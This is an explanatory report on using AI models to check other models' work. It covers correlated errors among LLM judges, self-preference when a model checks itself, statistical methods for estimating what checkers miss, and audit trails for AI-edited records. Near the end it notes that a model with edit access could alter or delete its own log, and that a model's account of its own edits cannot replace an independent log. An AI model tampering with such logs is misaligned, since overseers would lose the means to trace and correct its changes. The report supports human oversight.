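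Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever both models made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A business that uses a company's best model to grade that company's cheaper one could therefore underestimate the cheaper model's error rate.

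Counting agreements alone can exaggerate how similar two models are, since two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the agreement between two models, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, and so agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

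The team had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Similarity and marks still correlated, at between 0.35 and 0.65, after the team controlled for the answering models' accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen had scored lower than the Llama on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%).

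Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They could not establish the cause. The effect may be smaller in record checking, because the judges in their study had only their own knowledge, whereas a judge with the scan or transcript can look up the answer.

### Tests of 2026 models

Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, as judges on 400 pairs of responses. Each judge picked the better response in each pair. The judges' choices matched trusted labels 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar ratio, about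 7.4, for two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time.

Using different companies' models barely helped. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Adjusting for how difficult the items were for smaller models made almost no difference.

The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of five small open models than with each other's, with an average correlation of 0.07. But the small models were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 11% for the six leading models. On these averages, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.5% of items, while a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on about 4.8%. The mixed pair would also disagree on 35% of items instead of 11%, leaving someone about three times as many disagreements to settle.

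Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task that is closer to checking a record than choosing the better response is. Nine models from seven developers had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A checker makes much the same decision when it compares a statement in a note with a passage in the transcript. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Most of these models were older than the ones Hossain and colleagues tested.

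The average correlation between errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes for $k$ judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6. The result measures how much information the votes contain, so it doesn't mean any two of the models would do as well as all nine. Still, the panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single model on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Having the models reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

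Some of these shared errors may be faults in the reference answers. If most people read a sentence one way and a careful reader would read it another, all nine models could be right and still be marked wrong. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to about 2.7 independent votes, higher than on the full set but still far below nine.

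Counting every vote as separate evidence can also overstate how certain a difference between two products is. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 comparisons, each judged by ten small models. A test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

### Replacing the checker with a different model

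Having a model check its own work seems to be the weakest arrangement. Jin and colleagues had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then, in a new session, judge whether each of their answers was correct. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

The team also gave every model the wrong answers of the other five, without saying which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than the others', even after the team allowed for some checkers being lenient and some models' errors being more convincing. The odds that a model accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. A checker that accepts 60% of another model's errors would then accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

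Lu and colleagues similarly found the smallest gains when models checked themselves and the largest when the checker came from a different family of related models. The gains shrank as the two models' answers became more similar.

An error that is hard to find can look like one the checker shares. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models mark solutions to very hard maths problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 was also worst on Gemini's solutions, so the errors may have been hard to spot rather than missed through a bias towards its own work. A different model is also of little use as a checker if it can't follow the work. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker checker, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions.

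*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested a second model on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Opus reviewed them in new sessions, and GPT-5.4 reviewed them separately.

| Two reviews of each item | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Opus twice | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Opus once and GPT-5.4 once | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

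The second model seems to help here, but perhaps only because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer. On the 29 items with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Opus.

In these results, Opus missed 94 planted errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses had been independent, the two models would have had about 54 in common. They had 65, which gives a correlation $\varphi$ of roughly 0.31.

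Song's preprint has a single author, and nobody audited its scoring program by hand. The program matched findings to the planted errors by searching for words from a Korean answer key, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main run were in English. The program may therefore have missed some of what Opus found, which could have exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

In their audit of AI scribes, Fox and colleagues added a second model family and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5's strict review. The share of possible errors that were upheld rose by only one percentage point, a change that could be chance.

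However, GPT-5.5 alone upheld 17.8% of the candidates, compared with 9.3% for Opus, and would have flagged about twice as many notes. The larger panel upheld 38 candidates that Opus had rejected and rejected 25 that Opus had upheld, so most of the changes cancelled out in the total. A stable total is therefore weak evidence that a panel has identified the right errors. The choice of the third model, which settles disagreements, also matters, because a different one could have moved the total towards either GPT-5.5's count or Opus's.

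### Giving the checker different evidence or a narrower question

Two models can share an error because they read the same faulty material, as in some of the workflows for the register of US doctors. If text recognition dropped a name, replacing one of the models would not restore it, but going back to the page image might. A bank statement is a better check on an invoice total than an image of the invoice, because the statement doesn't depend on anyone reading the invoice.

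Hiding the first answer from the checker is an easier option, and it makes sense for human reviewers who might otherwise adopt a machine's suggestion. It helped much less with the models Jin and colleagues tested. When a model answered a question again without seeing its original wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it 79% of the time.

A narrower question worked better. When the model's second answer differed from its first, the software prompted it for the smallest visible difference between them, such as whether a shadow was on the left or the right. A new session of the same model, given neither answer, then checked only for that feature, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This withdrew 2,809 of the wrong acceptances (23.9%) and 1,064 of the correct ones (12.1%).

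For a table, the equivalent might be to ask "Which word is printed next to 13 February?" instead of "Is 13 February the invoice date?" A checker that answers "Delivered" has found the error in the theatre's invoice table without judging the whole row. This version is untested, and the models in the experiment were much smaller than leading commercial ones.

Feeding a checker's verdict back to the model being checked can entrench an error. Jin and colleagues ran a five-round loop in which a model answered, checked its own answer and tried again. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but had passed the model's own check. The loop corrected fewer than 6%.

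A checker of a different technical type isn't necessarily more independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with cheaper models built to make decisions. The two kinds tended to be wrong on the same items, so using one after the other helped little. Possible reasons include that every judge read too literally, that the human ratings followed unstated rules, and that the raters disagreed with each other, but the data were not enough to tell which applied.

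A conventional program, such as one that checks whether net plus VAT equals the total, is the most clearly independent checker because it can't share a language model's bias toward plausible answers.

### Combining models with people

People may add more independence than another model does. Kohli estimated that ten human answers per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison probably overstates people's advantage, because Kohli drew the human answers at random from a pool of 100 and so could not detect habits that two particular people share.

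A human reviewer can therefore be useful even if they miss more errors than a judge does. Suppose a judge misses 20% of errors, a reviewer misses 40%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.1. Together they would miss about 50 of the 500 errors in the earlier example. Two judges that each miss 20%, with a correlation of 0.5, would miss 60. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. A reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may follow it, which would raise the correlation.

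Many organisations prefer to have people read only the records a judge has flagged. This saves time and lets reviewers remove false alarms, but they never see the errors the judge missed.

If people review only the items on which models disagree, they miss the errors all the models share and may still have a lot to read. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. People reviewing the other 681 items would have seen 251 of the panel's 280 errors. An ordinary batch with fewer ambiguous cases should need less review.

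People who review a sample of what the models flagged may still learn little about what the models rejected. In Fox and colleagues' study, two clinicians checked samples of the errors that the AI panel had upheld. Without knowing it, they also saw 13 candidates that the panel had considered important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors.

Both models in the panel worked under the strict instruction described earlier. Two model families can therefore miss the same error because they follow the same rule, regardless of what their training has in common. The clinicians may also have been too willing to accept what the team showed them, since they rejected only one item in total. With 13 rejected candidates, it's hard to say more.

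### When AI checking is enough

Whether a person needs to read every record depends on how many errors the organisation can tolerate. If it could accept missing 30 of the 500 errors in the earlier example, two judges that each miss 20% would need a correlation of no more than 0.125. The correlation was about 0.31 for Song's pair and 0.56 for the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, although neither figure comes from checking ordinary records.

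The evidence for relying on models alone is strongest where the checker can test a definite claim against material it has been given, as with the maths and logic problems in Lu and colleagues' study and the statements in hospital summaries. Stanford's checker usually agreed with clinicians about the hospital statements, but that result doesn't show how often it caught unsupported ones, and it doesn't cover omissions. On Song's planted errors, the better pair of reviews still missed 43%.

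An organisation would therefore need to test its own combination of writer and checker. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models against answers known to be correct. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to choose between ways of combining votes, but their more elaborate voting rules rarely helped. In 11 tests on factual claims and computer code, none met the team's criteria for an improvement over a simple majority. If the organisation finds that its judges miss the same errors, changing how they vote is unlikely to be enough. It would do better to give one of them different evidence or have people read some of the records that both judges passed.

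## Measuring the checkers: samples, planted errors and reference answers

The most direct way to learn what a checker misses is to read some of the records it passed. Other methods take less work and estimate the misses from known errors, a second checker or a small set of trusted answers. All of these methods depend on someone correctly deciding what counts as an error.

### Random samples

Many organisations review only the records that a checker flags, which measures its precision but not its detection rate. Suppose the checker flags 50 of 1,000 notes and reviewers confirm an error in 45 of them. The checker caught 90% of the bad notes if 5 of the other 950 are bad, but 15% if 255 are, and reviewing only the flagged notes can't show which is true.

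Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report an extreme example from their own company, whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. An automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions of the agent flagged none of 100 test conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 separate defects. A team that reviewed only flagged conversations would have missed them all. In a set of 220 conversations, the system's AI judge wrote notes about suspected faults in 125, but these had no effect because the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

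To estimate how many errors a checker missed, reviewers need a random sample of the records it passed. Suppose a checker reads 10,000 notes and flags 800, of which 400 really have an error. Reviewers then read a random 300 of the 9,200 passed notes and find errors in 6, or 2%. At that rate, about 184 of the passed notes have errors, so the checker's detection rate is about 400 in 584, or 68%. The 95% confidence interval for the 2% runs from 0.9% to 4.3%, so the detection rate could be from about 50% to 83%.

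If the reviewers find no errors in the sample, the error rate could still be above zero. With an error rate of $p$, the chance that 300 random records are all sound is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01$$

If a check of 300 items finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the sample size. Zhang and colleagues applied it to their gate, which had caught 0 of 23 defects, and got an upper limit of about 13% for its detection rate.

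Random samples are poor at finding rare errors. If one record in 1,000 has a particular error, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 records is

$$1 - 0.999^{300} \approx 0.26$$

or 26%. About three samples in four would contain no example of it. To bring the upper limit down from 1% to 0.1%, reviewers would need about 3,000 records without an error.

Reviewers would also need to catch every error in the sample. If a reviewer catches only half the errors and finds none in 300 records, the full set of records could still have an error rate of up to about 2%. Taking the 300 records from a handful of documents is risky, because errors often cluster by document and the sample may happen to include only good scans.

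### Planted errors

When natural errors are rare, somebody can add known ones. Suppose a council officer takes a copy of a table of planning decisions, changes 50 values, and keeps a list of the changes. A checker then finds 40 of the 50 planted errors, along with 24 natural ones that were already in the table. Its detection rate on the planted errors is 80%. If it is equally good at finding natural errors, the table originally contained about

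$$\frac{24}{40/50} = 30$$

of them, and 6 are still there.

Fifty planted errors give only a rough detection rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 67% to 89%, which would put the number of natural errors between 27 and 36. The estimate also assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, and it can be further off if they aren't. Almost any checker will notice a planted error that changes 12 parking spaces to 2,100. If the checker finds only 60% of natural errors, the 24 it found are part of a total of 40, and 16 are still in the table.

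Some evidence suggests that planted errors are easier to detect. Fox and colleagues measured how often an AI judge scored a flawed text below its correct version, where guessing would give 0.5. The rate was 0.939 for additions and alterations the team made itself, but 0.827 for errors curated by physicians. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the judge had no transcript to check the physicians' texts against.

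Tests with planted errors can also understate how often a checker catches faulty notes. The team's omission detectors, discussed earlier, flagged a larger share of faulty real notes than of test notes with a single planted omission. One detector marked about 2.0 facts as missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per test note. A note with several errors gives a checker several chances to flag it, so the detection rate per note depends on how many errors each note contains.

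To make planted errors more realistic, the officer could copy the kinds of error that reviewers found in earlier random samples, in similar proportions. Planting fifty wrong dates would not measure how well the checker finds omissions. Even a realistic mix would lean towards easier errors, because it could include only types that reviewers had already found.

Planted errors can also test the whole process, not just the judge. If the company with the ordering agent had put known faults into test conversations and checked whether the gate stopped them, it would have learned that the judge's notes were not being used. Planting errors in a copy of the system is safer, because errors planted in a working system have to be reliably removed afterward.

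### The overlap between two checkers

Two checkers can provide an estimate of the number of errors without any planted ones. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one checker finds 40 real errors in a ledger, another finds 30, and 20 errors are on both lists. The first checker found 20 of the second one's 30 errors, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the errors in the ledger, there are

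$$\frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Together the checkers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain.

This calculation assumes that the checkers' misses are independent. If both tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, they overlap more than independent checkers would, and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are really 100 errors. Independent checkers that found 40 and 30 of them would have about 12 in common. With a correlation of about 0.36 between their misses, they would have 20 in common, as in the example. The same counts can therefore mean 10 undetected errors or 50.

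Song's test of two AI reviewers, described earlier, can be used to check the method because Song planted a known number of errors, 150. Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. From these counts, the formula estimates 102 errors in total. Someone relying on it would have expected 17 errors to remain after both reviews, when 65 did.

The estimate can also be too high. If the person comparing the lists fails to match five errors that appear on both, the overlap falls from 20 to 15 and the estimate rises to 80. False alarms that appear on only one list also inflate the estimate, so someone has to remove them first. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, especially when both checkers are language models. A person working from the paper invoices and a program working from bank payments would be a better pair, because they are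 less likely to miss the same errors.

### Correcting a flag rate

A clinic that knows its checker's detection rate and false alarm rate can use the share of notes the checker flags to estimate how many of all its notes are faulty, without finding every faulty one. Rogan and Gladen published this method for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI judges.

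Let $\theta$ be the share of notes with an error, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. The checker flags a share $d$ of the bad notes and a share $f$ of the sound ones, so the total share it flags is

$$p = d\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{d - f}$$

The formula works only if $d$ and $f$ differ, because a checker that flags good and bad notes equally often provides no information about how many are bad. The derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes the same condition.

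Suppose the clinic runs the fact-by-fact omission pipeline described earlier on 1,000 notes, and it flags 80. In tests, the pipeline flagged 24.6% of notes with an omission and 2.7% of complete notes. The estimate is then

$$\theta = \frac{0.08 - 0.027}{0.246 - 0.027} \approx 0.24$$

So a flag rate of 8% suggests that about 24% of the notes have an omission, three times as many as the pipeline flagged. Out of 1,000 notes, the 242 with an omission would produce about 60 flags and the 758 complete notes about 20, for a total of 80, or 8%.

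The confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend is wide here, roughly 6% to 37%. Most of that width comes from the false alarm rate, because the test had only 112 complete notes, of which the pipeline flagged 3. Dividing by $d - f$, which is only about 0.22, also magnifies any error in the numerator more than fourfold.

The table shows what happens to the same 8% flag rate when the other two numbers change.

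| Source of the two rates | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Estimated share with an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test notes | 24.6% | 2.7% | 24% |
| Test notes, lowest plausible false alarm rate | 24.6% | 0.9% | 30% |
| Test notes, highest plausible false alarm rate | 24.6% | 7.6% | 2% |
| Real notes from commercial scribes | 51.7% | 22.4% | −49% |

*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible, whenever the flag rate is below the false alarm rate. In this example, a negative share would mean that the real-note rates don't apply to the clinic's notes.

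The clinic therefore has to measure both rates on notes like its own. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad notes changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same, but a new scribe or a different kind of consultation could easily change those rates. In one of their examples, the judge detected 70% of wrong answers and flagged 10% of right ones. About 200 examples labelled by people were enough to narrow the interval to under ten percentage points, though a weaker judge would need more.

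Researchers sometimes have to assume that a checker's measured accuracy rates also apply to cases they didn't test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of reviewers had made similar points about scientific papers. In a test, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the team used those rates to correct its judgements on 65,704 pairs. The test included no pairs of two human reviewers, and the paper describes the assumption that the rates also apply to those pairs as plausible but untested.

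Comparing two products is even riskier. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two small language models' answers to exam questions. One judge accepted right answers more often than wrong ones by 38 percentage points for one model's biology answers, but by only 9 points for the other's. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In simulations, when this gap differed enough between the models, the corrected comparison was worse than the uncorrected one. A hospital that compares two scribes should therefore label some notes from each.

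The formula can't be used for the ordering company's gate, because with no flags, no false alarms and a detection rate of zero, it becomes zero divided by zero.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method combines a small set of human verdicts with a judge's verdicts on a much larger set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions. To estimate the share of notes with an error, the formula is

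$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict on a note, 1 if it flags the note and 0 if it passes it. $Y_j$ is the human verdict on the same scale. The first term is the share the judge flags among $N$ notes that no person has checked. The second is how much the judge overstates the share of bad notes, measured on $n$ notes that people have checked.

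Suppose a judge flags 9% of 10,000 notes. People check another 400 from the same period, chosen at random, and find errors in 96, or 24%. The judge flags 24 of those 96 and 8 of the 304 sound notes, which is 8% of the sample. It has therefore understated the share of bad notes by 16 points, and the estimate for the clinic is

$$0.09 - (0.08 - 0.24) = 0.25$$

The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f}}{N}}$$

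where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the differences between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the judge's verdicts. In the example, this gives a margin of 4.1 percentage points either way. The 400 human verdicts alone would have given 4.2. All 10,000 judge verdicts have added almost nothing, because this judge misses three-quarters of the bad notes.

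A better judge would have helped much more. If it had flagged 86 of the 96 bad notes and the same 8 sound ones, the margin would have been about 2.2 points. People working without a judge would have needed to check around 1,400 notes to get the same margin.

A very bad judge can make the result less precise. One that flagged notes by tossing a coin would widen the margin to about 6.5 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight that depends on how useful they are. A weight of 1 gives the same result as the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human verdicts.

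This method measures the judge's error on a sample from the same notes, so unlike the correction of a flag rate, it doesn't need the judge's detection rate from an earlier test. But people have to label a fresh sample for each product. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can be biased if the labelled notes come from a different clinic or from before a software update. The labelled notes must also be separate from any used to tune the judge. The formula treats every $Y_j$ as correct, so if the people labelling the notes miss a third of the errors, the estimate will be about a third too low, however many notes the judge reads.

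### Errors in the reference answers

Researchers who test medical summaries often use notes written by clinicians as reference answers. Fox and colleagues planned to do this in their study of omissions, but first had a model compare the notes with the consultation transcripts. The audit covered 98 notes from two public collections, one of British consultations with actors as patients and one of simulated US visits. Every note had at least one discrepancy that could change how a reader understood or treated the patient.

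| | British notes | US notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Discrepancies of any importance | 1,030 | 703 |
| Material discrepancies | 566 | 320 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Missing facts, as a share of all discrepancies | 56% | 51% |

Some notes also turned a doctor's tentative remark into a firm statement. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

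The 100% figure is less serious than it sounds, because a single model did the auditing under a strict rule and the British clinicians had deliberately written short case summaries, which were bound to leave things out. The model also applied a demanding standard of completeness. On consultations the team had written itself, the model listed an average of 42 facts that a good note should contain, while the human authors listed 24.

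The team tested the model that listed the facts by comparing its lists with the authors' lists for 27 of those consultations. The model had found 646 of the authors' 650 facts. This is good evidence that the model rarely overlooks something in a transcript, but it doesn't show that the discrepancies the model reports are real or that they matter. A physician on the team checked eight of the note repairs and endorsed them all, but could see the model's conclusion in each case.

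The people's lists were also incomplete. A comparison in the other direction showed that they lacked 13 important facts across 7 of 30 consultations. After the team repaired the 98 clinicians' notes, 17 still failed its strictest check.

Errors in the reference answers can make a good checker look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes have an error, but the reference answers mark only 80 of them. A perfect checker would flag all 100 and appear to have raised 20 false alarms. A checker that flagged only those 80 would appear to be perfect, so anyone choosing between the two by score would pick the worse one.

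One partial remedy is to check the source whenever a checker and the reference answer disagree. In this example, that would uncover the 20 errors the perfect checker found. It wouldn't uncover an error that both had missed, because the two would agree.

### What the clinicians' blind checks can show

In Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes, two clinicians checked the AI panel's decisions. One was a physician on the research team, and the other had no part in the study. Each received the full notes and transcripts, with a shuffled mix of errors the panel had upheld and important ones it had rejected, without knowing which ones the panel had upheld.

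| | Upheld by the panel | Refused by the panel | All items judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician on the team | 20 of 21 genuine | 9 of 9 genuine | 29 of 30 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 genuine | 4 of 4 genuine | 16 of 16 |

Taken alone, the results for upheld errors suggest that the panel's precision was high, but the samples are small. The 95% intervals extend down to about 77% for the physician and 76% for the independent clinician.

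The refused items complicate this, because the clinicians accepted nearly everything. Rejecting most of the refused items would have shown that they could tell a real error from a doubtful one, and that the panel drew the line in much the same place. A clinician who ticked "genuine" every time without reading anything would have scored 16 out of 16. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the checks therefore can't show whether nearly all the items were real errors or whether clinicians tend to accept a proposed error when asked to check it.

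Some evidence supports the first explanation. The refused items came from those that the strict panel had rated as important, so many may well have been real. The physician on the team also didn't always approve candidates. In another session, they reviewed ten omissions that the panel had refused, gave a verdict on eight, and found that none of those had been wrongly refused. But that session involved a different question and a different sample, so it doesn't show how readily they would accept a false error in the main check.

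Both clinicians also graded how serious the errors were without seeing the existing grades. The physician gave a higher grade to 4 of the 20 errors they had upheld, and the independent clinician's grade differed on 3 of 12. This suggests they were thinking about the items and not simply approving them, but it doesn't test whether they would have noticed if a reported error wasn't real.

Adding false items would test that directly. A researcher could write ten plausible but false complaints, such as "the note omits the penicillin allergy" for a note that records it, and mix them in with the rest. A clinician who rejects half of such items has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting all ten. If she accepted all ten, her approval of the other complaints would be very weak evidence that they were true.

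The two clinicians also checked different items, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed. They may not have agreed often. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither clinician's check could reveal an error that the models had not proposed. To find such errors, clinicians would have to compare whole notes with the transcripts, without a list of suspected errors. They would still miss some, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' planted-error study did.

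### Where the checking can stop

If people check the judge, someone can still ask who checks the people, and so on. Adding another model at the top doesn't end this regress, because it may miss some of the same errors as the models below it. There are better places to stop checking.

A fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment makes a good reference answer. If the theatre treasurer changes £420 to £402 in a copy of her invoice table, she knows the new figure is wrong. She can also confirm from the bank statement that £420 left the account, without asking a reviewer. But each of these facts covers only a narrow question, and even a planted error may need checking. Fox and colleagues found that facts they had tried to remove from notes still appeared there in other words.

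Reviewers can also stop when further checking couldn't change the decision. Suppose a clinic has decided to reject any scribe that makes errors in more than 10% of its notes, and reviewers find errors in 25% of a large random sample. The true rate could be below 10% only if the reviewers were wrong about more than half of the notes they marked as bad. A senior doctor could recheck 30 of those notes, and if she confirms 27, there is little reason to go further. Any errors the reviewers missed would only strengthen the case for rejecting the scribe.

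The same reviewers couldn't show that only one record in 1,000 is wrong. If they mistakenly mark 1% of sound records as bad, in a batch of 10,000 records with 10 real errors they will report about 100 errors that don't exist. Reference answers have to be considerably more accurate than the records they are used to check. As models get better at copying and summarising, ordinary human review will no longer be accurate enough for some kinds of record, and organisations will need double reading or some outside fact to measure the remaining errors.

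Some questions about a record have no factual answer. Two careful doctors may agree on everything that was said in a consultation and still disagree about whether the note should mention that the patient lives alone. More checking will show how much they disagree, but not who is right. For these questions, the chain of checkers checking other checkers can end only when someone decides on a standard and writes it down. Reviewers can then check whether a note meets the standard, which is easier than judging whether it is good.

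A written standard seems to improve agreement. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of various details without a rubric, their agreement was 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance. With a rubric that defined each grade and gave examples, agreement between two models was 0.66. The second test used a different pair of models and a larger set of details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. A rubric can also produce consistent grades while leaving out something that matters. If it treats a patient's living arrangements as unimportant, every reviewer may apply it correctly and pass a note that a social worker would find useless.

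A detection rate describes one checker working on one kind of record, so it can go out of date. When a vendor updates its AI scribe, or a clinic starts using a new template, the errors may change in type or become harder to find. The clinic then needs a new sample, even if the old one was large and everyone agreed on the answers.

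## Audit trails, outside auditors and legal responsibility

Some errors get past every check and are discovered only when somebody disputes an entry, perhaps years later. The organisation then has to work out where the error came from, which other records share it and who is responsible. It can do this only if it has kept an audit trail, a protected log of who or what created or changed a record, when, and from which source.

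### What to keep

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The source, such as the scan or recording | Deciding whether the entry is wrong at all |
| The AI draft before anyone edited it | Telling the model's errors from the reviewer's |
| The model's name and version, its settings and the full prompt | Finding other records made in the same way |
| Every change, with the old value, the new value, the time and the author | Dating the error and restoring the right value |

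If a program saves only the latest version, the first edit overwrites the draft. Running the model again may not reproduce it, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input, and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that wrote it.

An AI judge's verdicts need the same audit trail as drafts. Fox and colleagues' strict and lenient reviews showed that a verdict can depend heavily on the prompt, so "passed by AI review" means little unless the trail includes the prompt.

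Models also need accounts of their own. If a model works under an officer's login, the log will attribute its edits to her.

Keeping recordings and drafts creates a risk that private information will leak. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a hospital where an unapproved AI transcription tool recorded patient information discussed at a meeting and sent the notes to current and former staff. A clinic could delete the recordings after checking a sample of each month's notes and keep only the transcripts, but it would then have no way to tell whether a transcript was right.

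### Tracing one disputed entry

In the imaginary planning decision described earlier, the council allowed a workshop with parking for 12 cars. Suppose the council's table lists 21, and a new owner has marked out 21 spaces. Two years after the table went into use, a neighbour complains, and an officer looks up the history of the entry.

| Date | Author | Action | Parking spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
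| 3 March | Copying model, version 4, prompt 12 | Created the entry from page 2 of the scan | 12 |
| 5 March | Planning officer | Compared the entry with the scan and approved it | 12 |
| 9 June | Editing model, version 2, prompt 3 | Converted the table to a new layout | 21 |
| 10 June | Format-checking program | Passed the entry | 21 |

The scan shows 12, so the entry is wrong, and the error dates from 9 June. Without this history, the council would have known only that the number was wrong, that a model had copied the page and which officer had approved the result. It would probably have blamed the model or the officer, though neither made the error.

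The officer changes the value back to 12 by adding a new line to the log, with a reason, and leaves the old lines in place. She then looks for other damage from the same job. A layout change should not alter any values, so a program can compare the copies from before and after 9 June and list the differences. Replacing the whole table with the earlier copy would be quicker, but it would erase two years of legitimate changes.

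The wrong number may also have spread to other records, such as a summary of parking across the district. The officer can find and correct those records only if their audit trails list the table and its version as a source.

The audit trail can't reveal a typing mistake on the original 1987 page, because the copying and the approval would both look correct in the log.

### Protecting the log from the model

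A model that has permission to edit a folder may be able to edit or delete a log stored there. It could do this by accident, for example when told to tidy up old files. Separate software should therefore write the log to a system the model can't change. The model's own description of its edits can't replace this log, because it is also model output and may be wrong.

Checksums, the short codes described earlier, can make later tampering visible. The logging software calculates a code for each entry from that entry and the code before it:

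$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous code and $H$ is the checksum method. If somebody changes an entry from March, its code and every later code change. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the council might send the latest code to an outside auditor every night. A rewritten log would then not match the code the auditor holds. The codes protect entries only after the software has written them, so an entry that was false from the start, or an edit that the software never logged, would go unnoticed.

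### How Ontario chose its AI scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors from which health-care providers can buy AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario examined how the agency chose them and published the results in May 2026.

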